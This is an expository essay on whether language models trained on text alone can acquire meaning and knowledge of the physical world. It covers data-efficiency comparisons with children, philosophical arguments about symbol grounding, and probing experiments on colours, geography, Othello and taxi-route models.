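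Retinal implants are designed to send a raw image into the eye, but according to *Augmented reality powers a cognitive assistant for the blind*, everyone who used them remained legally blind despite decades of development. The paper's alternative is a headset that identifies objects and describes them aloud. A few spoken words can guide a person through a room, although they carry only a tiny fraction of the information in an image. This works because the software has already identified the objects and the listener already knows what a door is. It shows that language can efficiently update someone's knowledge of the world, but not that language can build that knowledge from scratch.

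### Children need far fewer words

If we count words instead of bytes, a model receives far more data than a child. Frank (2023) estimates that children in environments with limited language hear about 100,000 words a month, and that children in richer ones may hear up to ten times as many. That comes to about 16 to 156 million words by the age of 13, so 100 million is a reasonable round number. LeCun's figure for a model is 20 trillion words.

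| Learner | Words | A model's text, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, limited language | 6 million | 3.3 million times as much |
| Thirteen-year-old, typical | about 100 million | 200,000 times as much |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 50,000 times as much |

Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game, while a language model trained on as few words as a child hears produces incoherent text at best. *AI Learning Efficiency* concludes from a similar comparison that language models do not learn the way a general intelligence would.

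The comparison somewhat understates what the models learn. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages, while a leading model can write in dozens and also covers law, medicine and most programming languages. Some of the extra trillions of words go toward that breadth. After training, a model can also learn the rules of a new board game from a page of instructions. But breadth doesn't explain why a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters does so much worse than the child.

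LeCun's explanation would be that children learn how the world works through their senses, so by the time they hear the word "cup" they only need to attach it to something they already know. If so, missing sensory data would account for much of the gap. Blind children are evidence against a purely visual version of this explanation, because they learn to talk at roughly the usual age, with some early delays, and don't need trillions of words to make up for what they can't see. Touch, movement and conversation might still teach them how the world works.

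The other explanation is that children have a better way of learning. They may be born with useful expectations about objects and people. Zheng and Meister estimate that the genome could contribute at most about 0.8 GB, which is tiny next to 90 TB of text but ten times what a child would take in by the age of four at 10 bits per second. Children can also ask questions, and adults tend to talk to them about whatever the children are looking at. A language model starts from random parameters and learns from text that isn't adapted to what the model has failed to understand.

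In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries have learned a good deal of English grammar, which suggests that better methods can close part of the gap without any sensory data. In 2024 the organisers added a track that supplied images with some of the text, and no entry beat their baseline models. That result counts slightly against the sensory explanation, but captioned photographs are a poor substitute for four years of handling objects. The evidence so far suggests that poor learning methods explain at least some of the gap, but how much of the rest comes from missing senses is still an open question.

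An inefficient learner can still reach a high level if it has enough data. In the version of the argument that Le summarises, 10 trillion tokens was nearly all the good text on the public internet, but on LeCun's later slide, models already train on three times as much. If text runs out, developers will need a more efficient method or another kind of data, and they could use either while still generating one token at a time.

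## Whether words can have meaning without contact with the world

The bandwidth argument concerns how much a learner can find out about the world from text. A more basic objection is that a system that encounters only words cannot know what any of them are about, however many it reads. This is called the grounding problem, where "grounding" means the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they stand for.

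### Three versions of the objection

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more unknown characters. Somebody who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know from experience what people tend to write about. Harnad thought it impossible for somebody learning a first language. His argument is:

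1. A pure symbol system handles symbols according to their shapes alone.
2. Linking symbols to other symbols never links them to the things they stand for.
3. Therefore the symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them.

Harnad was criticising the AI of his day, which applied explicit rules to symbols. He saw neural networks as part of the solution, because they could learn to name basic categories from sensory input. Other categories could then be learned through language. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and has read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as some words are tied to perception. The image encoders in today's multimodal models do something close to what Harnad proposed, so his argument is mainly a problem for text-only models. *A Primer on Computational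 Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the argument directly to text-only models, since written words are symbols too.

The best-known version for language models comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages in English through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict their replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help her.

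1. Meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which is about something outside language.
2. A system that learns only from the form of language never observes the other side of this relation.
3. It cannot reconstruct that side from form alone, however much form it observes.
4. Therefore it cannot learn meaning, and a sufficiently sensitive test will expose it.

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun concede more, accepting that a model gains some genuine understanding by learning to explain jokes and solve word problems. But they argue that language can convey only limited information. It works well for describing distinct objects and their properties, but badly for irregular shapes or the movements needed to surf a wave. Reading a musical score is different from hearing the music, and neither gives a person the skill to play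 it.

1. Much of what people know consists of images, mental simulations and practised skills.
2. Language conveys little of this knowledge, and people understand language only because they already have it.
3. Therefore a system trained on language alone will have a shallow understanding and never approach human intelligence.

LeCun still holds this view. In April 2026 he told an audience that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University.

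### Reference, understanding and ability

These arguments mix three questions: whether a model's words refer to anything, whether the model understands them, and whether it can do what an agent with understanding can do. The answers can differ. The words in a surgery textbook refer to organs, but the book does not understand them and cannot perform surgery. A robot might one day remove an appendix safely while philosophers still disagree about whether it understands what an appendix is.

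If general intelligence means human-level breadth of ability, only the question about ability bears on it directly. Harnad is mainly concerned with whether symbols have meaning of their own, though he also proposed testing a system's ability to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Browning and LeCun make claims about both understanding and ability. Bender and Koller start from a definition of understanding and end by predicting that the octopus in their thought experiment will fail.

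That last step is hard to test, because Bender and Koller allow that a model may succeed at a task without understanding. They discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated sentence. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can explain any success this way, their claim about understanding no longer predicts what a model will be unable to do.

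In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and its continuations included seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". This definite prediction had failed by May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text but could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Browning and LeCun wrote in 2022 that models could explain long division without being able to do it, and that the models' memory covered roughly a paragraph. Both claims are badly out of date, since models can now add 2,000 numbers in one turn and contribute to proofs with millions of lines. The failures came from particular models rather than from the limits of language.

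Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text, which is how they define a language model. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other data. Developers now train the leading models further on whether their programs run and their answers are right, so these models fall outside the definition.

### Whether a model's words refer

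If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the marks wouldn't be about anyone. Now suppose that a student called Luke, who has read this sentence and nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it to a friend. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. But the name in it still refers to Peano, even though Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel.

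*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses the example of Luke to introduce externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts to settle which trees the word covers. The words in a model's training text have this kind of history too, so the fact that the model has received only strings of symbols doesn't show that its words cannot refer.

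Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model counts as a member of the community, as Luke does and the ants do not. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and nobody has settled whether a model can have one. But Mandelkern and Linzen point out that we don't ask much of children in this respect. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to hold normal conversations, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano.

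This is a convincing answer to the claim that a speaker needs contact with a thing to refer to it. But it makes reference so easy that being able to refer to something is almost no evidence of ability. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything important about him, and Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model could refer to things in a field where it is completely incompetent.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states, which are vectors, can be about things independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and what it represents, solves the problem. Sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad proposed, links the word "football" to stored sights and movements. But those are also representations, so something still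 has to connect them to actual football.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of recordings from the whole lives of millions of people. Like a language model, the network would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They accept that the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, so their point doesn't weaken LeCun's complaint about data.

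Some theories hold that a state represents something only if it has a causal link to that thing and a history that gives it the function of tracking it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire because it has no such function. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so when one of them fires and there is no edge, its response is an error.

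This helps to explain why the training objective matters. Suppose an internal state leads a model to write "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". If the model is trained only to predict text, that state is working correctly whenever the writer made the same mistake. If training rewards true answers, the state produces an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human ratings can give a text-only model the history it needs. That seems to depend on what the raters do, since a rater who never checks an answer rewards whatever sounds right. Training on whether a program runs depends more clearly on something outside the text, but it grounds the model only in the behaviour of computers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that none of this settles whether models understand anything.

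### Whether understanding requires senses

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT appeared, in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that words could have meaning without contact with the world, because meaning does not depend mainly on what words refer to. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can be no such thing. We also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible kind, such as one made of glass, one that exists only online, or a scent used by intelligent ants. Something is a stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its conceptual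 role, the way it connects to other concepts. A model that has learned the right connections has therefore learned at least part of the meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these connections because human thought produced the text, much as the moon's movements reveal gravity. They also cite a result from physics showing that the geometry of a system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a single measurement followed over time. The analogy shows that a limited record can contain a surprising amount of information about its source, but not that text does so for all of human thought, which they treat as an empirical question. They agree that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what a coconut looks like.

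Those who argue from conceptual role that language models can grasp meaning rely partly on the fact that words with similar meanings have similar vectors in a model. One objection is that this is the wrong kind of evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally also require sensitivity to which statements follow from which. A model could place "hot" near "cold" without grasping that a cup of tea can't be both. This was a reasonable doubt about the models of 2022, but it is harder to maintain about systems that write long proofs in Lean, where every inference has to be valid.

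*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply even for logical words, the words it fits best. Many theorists hold that the meaning of "and" is determined by its rules of inference, which let one infer A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A and B separately. The paper maintains that "and" is still meaningless when a language model produces it. Even if that is right, the model can prove the same theorems, because the proof checker Lean accepts the same proofs whether or not the model's words have meaning.

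Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a deeper problem. A network of concepts can be perfectly consistent and still fit more than one world. In a mirror image of our world, people would call the side their hearts are on "left", as we do, and their books would match ours letter for letter. A learner with only the books could follow any written argument about left and right, but it couldn't know which of the two worlds the books came from. Relations between words therefore don't settle everything. But one labelled picture of a left hand would resolve this case for a learner that could see, so what the text leaves open may sometimes be quite small.

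The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, attacks the objection at its most general. He first gave the paper as a lecture in January 2023, two months before the New York University debate on the same question. In outline, the argument he attacks is:

1. A language model has no senses.
2. Nothing can really think unless it has senses.
3. Therefore a language model cannot really think.

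Against the second premise, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. It might think only about arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since we can conceive of such a being, he holds, we should accept that it is possible unless something rules it out. He considers several objections, including that concepts consist partly of sensory experience and that thinking depends on the body. He argues that the evidence supports each claim only for some thoughts, such as thoughts about the colour red. To rule out the pure thinker, the claim would have to hold for all thoughts, including the thought that two and two make four.

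He then supposes that the pure thinker can read and write. It could now learn about Barack Obama much as people who have never met him do, and know a lot of science and history. It would still only partly understand "red", bodily actions such as dancing, and arguably space.

Chalmers's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that a system without senses cannot think at all, but a much weaker reply to LeCun. It shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible. Chalmers doesn't show or claim that training on human text will produce one. His reader and writer would also lack a full grasp of space and bodily action, which is close to what LeCun says language models are missing.

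Chalmers also points out that an image file is a list of numbers, which could be written out as text. If a text-only model received all the information in the images this way, he would expect it to answer written questions about as well as a multimodal model of similar power. If so, the limit that Browning and LeCun describe comes from what people choose to write down, not from sequences of symbols as such. An autoregressive model can avoid that limit by learning from other kinds of sequence, as the video models do.

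### What a learner can work out from true statements

Bender and Koller compare learning English from text with learning a programming language from source code alone. They argue that a learner that had read every Java program on GitHub but had never seen one run could not know how to execute a program. Critics answered that real code contains tests. A programmer may write "x = 3" and then add a check that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write checks that pass, the text contains clues about what the code does.

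Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. The learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a representation of each expression that shows, without further help from the oracle, which expressions are equal in any context.

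If an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. To represent 2+6, it checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals 2+6. It will stop at the same string for 5+3, so the two expressions get the same representation.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. The counterexample uses small programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden constant M, which may be infinite. The learner can ask whether the check is true for n = 10 or for n = 1,000,000. If M is infinite, the answer is always yes. But whenever the learner stops asking, M could still be a finite number above the largest n it has tried, so no finite number of questions can establish that M is infinite.

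The result is less damaging to text-only models than the paper's title suggests. Someone who could run these programs but not look up M would get the same answers and face the same difficulty. The obstacle in this example is finite evidence, and contact with the world helps only if it reveals M. The positive result is also limited, because a learner can know that 2+6 and 5+3 are equal without knowing what a number is, just as Harnad's dictionary reader might work out which Chinese words are synonyms.

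The assumptions also make the learner's task easier than a language model's in some ways and harder in others. The oracle is never wrong, whereas people write many false things. But the learner must succeed exactly and in every case, which no human speaker does. Meaning in the formal model depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" would have to refer to the same dog whatever was happening in the room. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

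*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) measures how accurately a listener who can't observe the surroundings could recover what a speaker means on a particular occasion from the text, without requiring a perfect match. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint or a request to close the window. If the same words occur in both situations and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, no reader can tell which was meant. In the notation used for the cupboards and the mug, H(Y | T) stays above zero, where Y is now the speaker's meaning. This limit applies equally to a person reading a transcript. A model that receives a camera image or a description of the room has some of the missing context.

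### The octopus with a library

The octopus in the original story overhears two people exchanging news about their days, so it has very little to learn from. A language model is trained on engineering manuals, accident reports, laboratory results and arguments about why a shed collapsed. These texts record what happened when millions of people acted on the world. If wet ropes snap under a certain load, people who used them will have written about it.

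Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner that has worked out a rule doesn't need to memorise its consequences. GPT-3 could not have stored the answer to every addition problem people might give it. Similarly, an octopus that had learned from thousands of accounts how levers and ropes behave could give advice about a catapult nobody had built.

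Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to recognise and interpret the tests in code could learn what Java programs mean, but they say such a learner has access to "partial grounding" in addition to form. This creates a further difficulty, because a recipe followed by a comment that the cake sank also records an action and its result. If such records count as partial grounding, almost any large collection of text is partly grounded, and the octopus argument no longer applies to real language models. If they count only as form, then form can carry information about how the world responds to action, which casts doubt on the argument's third premise.

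| Task | Octopus with the islanders' messages | Octopus with a large library |
|---|---|---|
| Make small talk | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how to build a coconut catapult | No | Yes |
| Suggest how to use sticks against a bear | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Pick out a coconut from a pile of objects | No | Not reliably, without some link between words and what it senses |
| Know whether the rope on the island is rotten | No | No, unless someone tells it |
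| Build and aim the catapult | No | Not from reading alone |

The tasks in the second and third rows were supposed to reveal the octopus's lack of understanding, but language models can now do both. GPT-2 replied to the plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

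The argument still holds for the last three rows, and Bender and Koller have a better example of it than the bear. They imagine a model that has learned from English text and, separately, from a large collection of uncaptioned photographs, and they ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Even if the model has learned a great deal about dogs and sorted the photographs sensibly, its training hasn't shown which group of pictures goes with the word "dog". It could perhaps match the two by their structure, since dogs appear with leads and sofas in both, but only if the text and the images are similar enough in structure.

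Researchers can measure whether a language model's words have meaning without contact with the world. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that they should settle the question by examining what models have learned, not by thought experiment alone.

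## What text-only models know about the physical world

Researchers have tested what models trained only on text know about colours, directions, places and dates. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems. Newer work has confirmed some of the findings and corrected others.

### How a probe works

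As a language model reads a token, each layer of the network represents it as a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. In the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, the list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple function trained to read some property from this list. To look for latitude, researchers give the model many place names, record the state x for each one, and choose weights W and b so that

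latitude ≈ W · x + b

fits some of the places as closely as possible. They then test the same weights on the other places. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average latitude.

A high score does not mean that the model uses the information, as the rhyming experiments with open models showed.

The probe may also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose that the model records only which country a place is in, using a 1 or a 0 for each country. A probe could then learn

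latitude ≈ 47 · (in France) + 64 · (in Norway) + 0 · (in Kenya) + …

and score very well. The model would know the countries, but the probe would have learned the map from the researchers' answers.

One safeguard is to run the same probe on a much cruder representation of each word and see how much worse the probe performs. A better safeguard is to change the model's internal state and check whether its output changes accordingly.

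### Colours and directions

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how text-only models arrange colour words with how people see colours. The three models it used, including Google's BERT, learn by filling in missing words or spotting altered ones rather than by predicting the next token, so the results bear on what models can learn from text, not on autoregressive generation. To represent how people see colours, the paper used CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

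One test used 18 common colour words to check whether colours that look alike also have similar word vectors in a language model. With the words placed in standard sentences, similarities between vectors from BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with similarities in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate human vision. This means that BERT and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23.

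A second test looks more impressive, but some of the information about vision came from people. A linear function of BERT's vectors explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour chips than it did when the researchers shuffled the colours. Simple counts of which words occur together reached 70 to 72 points. The vector for each chip was an average of the vectors for colour words, weighted by how often 51 people had used each word for that chip, so even random vectors might have done fairly well.

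These results, like the colour knowledge of people born blind, suggest that text conveys something about how colours are related. But BERT matched human vision only loosely, and the match was worse for colour words that often appear in set phrases, such as "Red Army".

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a few examples could connect such relations to something outside ordinary text. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with labels such as "northeast" for a 1 in the top right corner. The examples came from one part of the compass, such as north and east, and GPT-3 had to label positions from another part, such as south and west. In the colour test, the examples paired numerical colour codes with their names, mostly for shades near one colour, and GPT-3 had to name colours elsewhere in the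 range.

GPT-3 could have memorised colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the labels. If someone points east and calls it "north", you can work out that they would call west "south". A model that understands the relations should do as well in the rotated world as in the true one, but do badly if the labels are scrambled at random. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct for concepts missing from the examples.

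| | Guessing within the category | True labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 16 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 13 | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | under 1 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

GPT-3 passed the rotation test, but it was wrong most of the time, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep Tuscan red". The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions.

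This partly answers Bender and Koller's example of a model that has learned about dogs from text and from photographs but cannot match the two. If the model already relates words to each other correctly, a few labelled examples may be enough to connect many of them to what they refer to. But grids and colour codes are easy to write as text, unlike most of what people perceive.

### Places and dates

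*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a world model in the Llama 2 models by probing them for the locations of 39,585 places and the dates of 37,539 historical figures. For the largest model, a linear probe predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.91 and the figures' years of death with an R² of 0.84. For locations within New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

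Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could itself build a map from country labels. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training, it tended to put that country's places in the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a real map in the model. They also found single neurons that responded to location or date. Holding one of these neurons at different values changed the decade that the smallest Llama 2 gave for a famous song, film or book, so the model uses at least some of this information.

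In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probing with static vectors. A static vector is a fixed summary of which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without running the name through a network, and also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The table covers the places and people that have an article vector.

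| | R² for latitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama 2 is clearly better at placing things on the globe, but its error of 758 km is about the distance from London to Geneva. Most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Giving every place its country's average latitude would yield an R² of 0.96. Within a country, the correlation between Llama 2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.36. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, they did worse on it than guessing the continent's average position for every place.

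Static vectors can do this well because of how people write. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. Word use therefore has roughly the shape of a map or a timeline. The clues can be very indirect. For example, names of places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to "UCLA".

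Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't show that a language model has a map; the model may still have one. This hardly matters for the argument about data. Whether the map is in the network or only in the statistics of its training text, the text conveys roughly where places are, though it's doubtful how precisely.

### A game board inside the network

The best evidence that next-token prediction can produce a model of a situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "D3, C5, F6", without the board or the rules.

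Othello-GPT's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

They then probed the network's internal state for the contents of each square. In the network's best layer, a probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Next they changed the internal state until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with one disc switched from white to black. The network's predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

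Linear probes had failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained on that distinction work, and adding a simple vector to the network's internal state changes its representation of the board. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong description. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that others have found similar records of the board in models trained on chess.

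The Othello experiments are a good argument against the claim that predicting the next token can teach only surface patterns, but a much weaker argument that text is enough to learn about the physical world. The list of moves determines the board, so everything the network needed was in its data, whereas a written account of someone cooking dinner leaves out most of what is in the kitchen. MetaOthello also points out that "world model" here means an internal record of the current state, which is less than the ability to predict how the world will respond to an action.

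### Taxi routes and orbits

A model can also predict sequences well and still seem to misrepresent what produces them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and the network did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned a coherent map.

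That conclusion now looks wrong for this network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found both intersections and streets represented in its internal state. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted an intersection into the state and gave the network a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets. When they changed the recorded position to one beside the destination, the network made the right final turn in at least one case for almost every intersection they could test.

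Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of its current position. The network stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns, and it may confuse one with another when the signal for the current position weakens. The signal weakens when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away. Training rides began nine moves from the destination, while test rides typically began 32 moves away. In the two kinds of failure where the signal had weakened most, strengthening it removed 56% and 75% of the probability the network assigned to illegal moves.

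Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network is unreliable outside familiar conditions. Even a correct map is of little use if the network can't identify its position on it. The failure resembles exposure bias, since it occurs in situations that training rarely included.

Their work on orbits reaches a similar conclusion by another method. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model trained on the paths of planets predicted new paths very accurately. To see what it had learned, the researchers tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new data about forces. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is

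F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions implied a nonsensical law instead.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who knows the shape of an orbit can predict a planet's position without thinking about forces. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately long before Newton explained them. But a person needs to know the forces to work out the path of a spacecraft that hasn't been launched. Neither experiment used human text, so both are evidence about learning to predict sequences, not about what text contains.

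### Whether text and image models converge

If text conveys the structure of the world, a model trained on text and a model trained on images should come to organise things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening as models improve. They called it the Platonic representation hypothesis, because images and text would be like the shadows in Plato's cave, different projections of one reality. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that if the hypothesis were true, the choice of data would not matter in the end, and developers might as well use text because it is the most convenient.

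The main measure uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the k other pictures that an image model treats as most similar. They do the same for the captions with a language model, and count how many of the neighbours match:

overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / k

Huh and colleagues then averaged this overlap over all the pairs. With 1,000 pairs and k = 10 nearest neighbours, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The researchers found that more capable language models had greater overlap with image models.

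Other measures compare the whole arrangement at once, and their results have held up badly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity score automatically. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly mismatched pairs, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The models still placed the same things near each other, but the distances between them did not match.

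It is less clear whether agreement keeps growing as language models improve. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that measures based on neighbours still rise with model size after the correction. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that for one family of models, LLaMA-1, the correction changes the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that the trend levels off for recent models. It also finds that image and text models agree about broad categories but organise the members of a category differently. For example, a text model may group spaniels with other dogs without arranging the breeds by how they look.

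The remaining agreement is still strong enough that matching some words between two models also aligns many others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used a set of words to find a single rotation that aligns the vectors of a text-only model with those of a model that also processes images. It then added the vector for a word outside that set to one region of a picture. The second model's output indicated that the object was present in that region only. This extends Patel and Pavlick's result from toy grids to photographs.

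LeCun accepts that models can converge but criticises how language models do so. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the design LeCun favours. A JEPA learns to predict an abstract summary of one piece of data from another. They prove that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Next-token prediction instead pairs parts of a single document, which they consider a poor substitute. In their experiments, training on same-scene pairs took 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction on the same text to reach the same agreement with image models. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with two image models more closely than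 any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters.

This result is strong evidence against the training objective, but it weakens LeCun's case against text as training data, because the small model learned from text. However, someone has to know which two texts describe the same scene, and they may know this from looking at the scene.

### What people know through their senses and movements

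Agreement about neighbours could still hide large gaps in what text conveys. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps. They asked models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Some questions were about emotion or size, such as how exciting a word is. Others asked how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, such as smelling a flower, or by moving a particular part of the body.

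The study tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. A model matched the human level on a feature if its ratings were at least as similar to one person's ratings as another person's were.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | Human-level matches across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as emotion and size | 7 | 16 of 28 |
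| Sensory, such as smell and touch | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands or feet | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six matches on sensory and motor features. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in improvement between features. In a comparison of Gemini with PaLM, the figure was 26%. Learning from images probably helped GPT-4, but it differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Xu and colleagues had little information about how either model was trained.

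A later experiment suggests that the ratings understate what the models have learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of some English words. Before this training, when the model rated how visual things are, its ratings had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though it accepts images. On a separate set of words, the training raised the correlation between the model's overall arrangement of concepts and the human one from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58.

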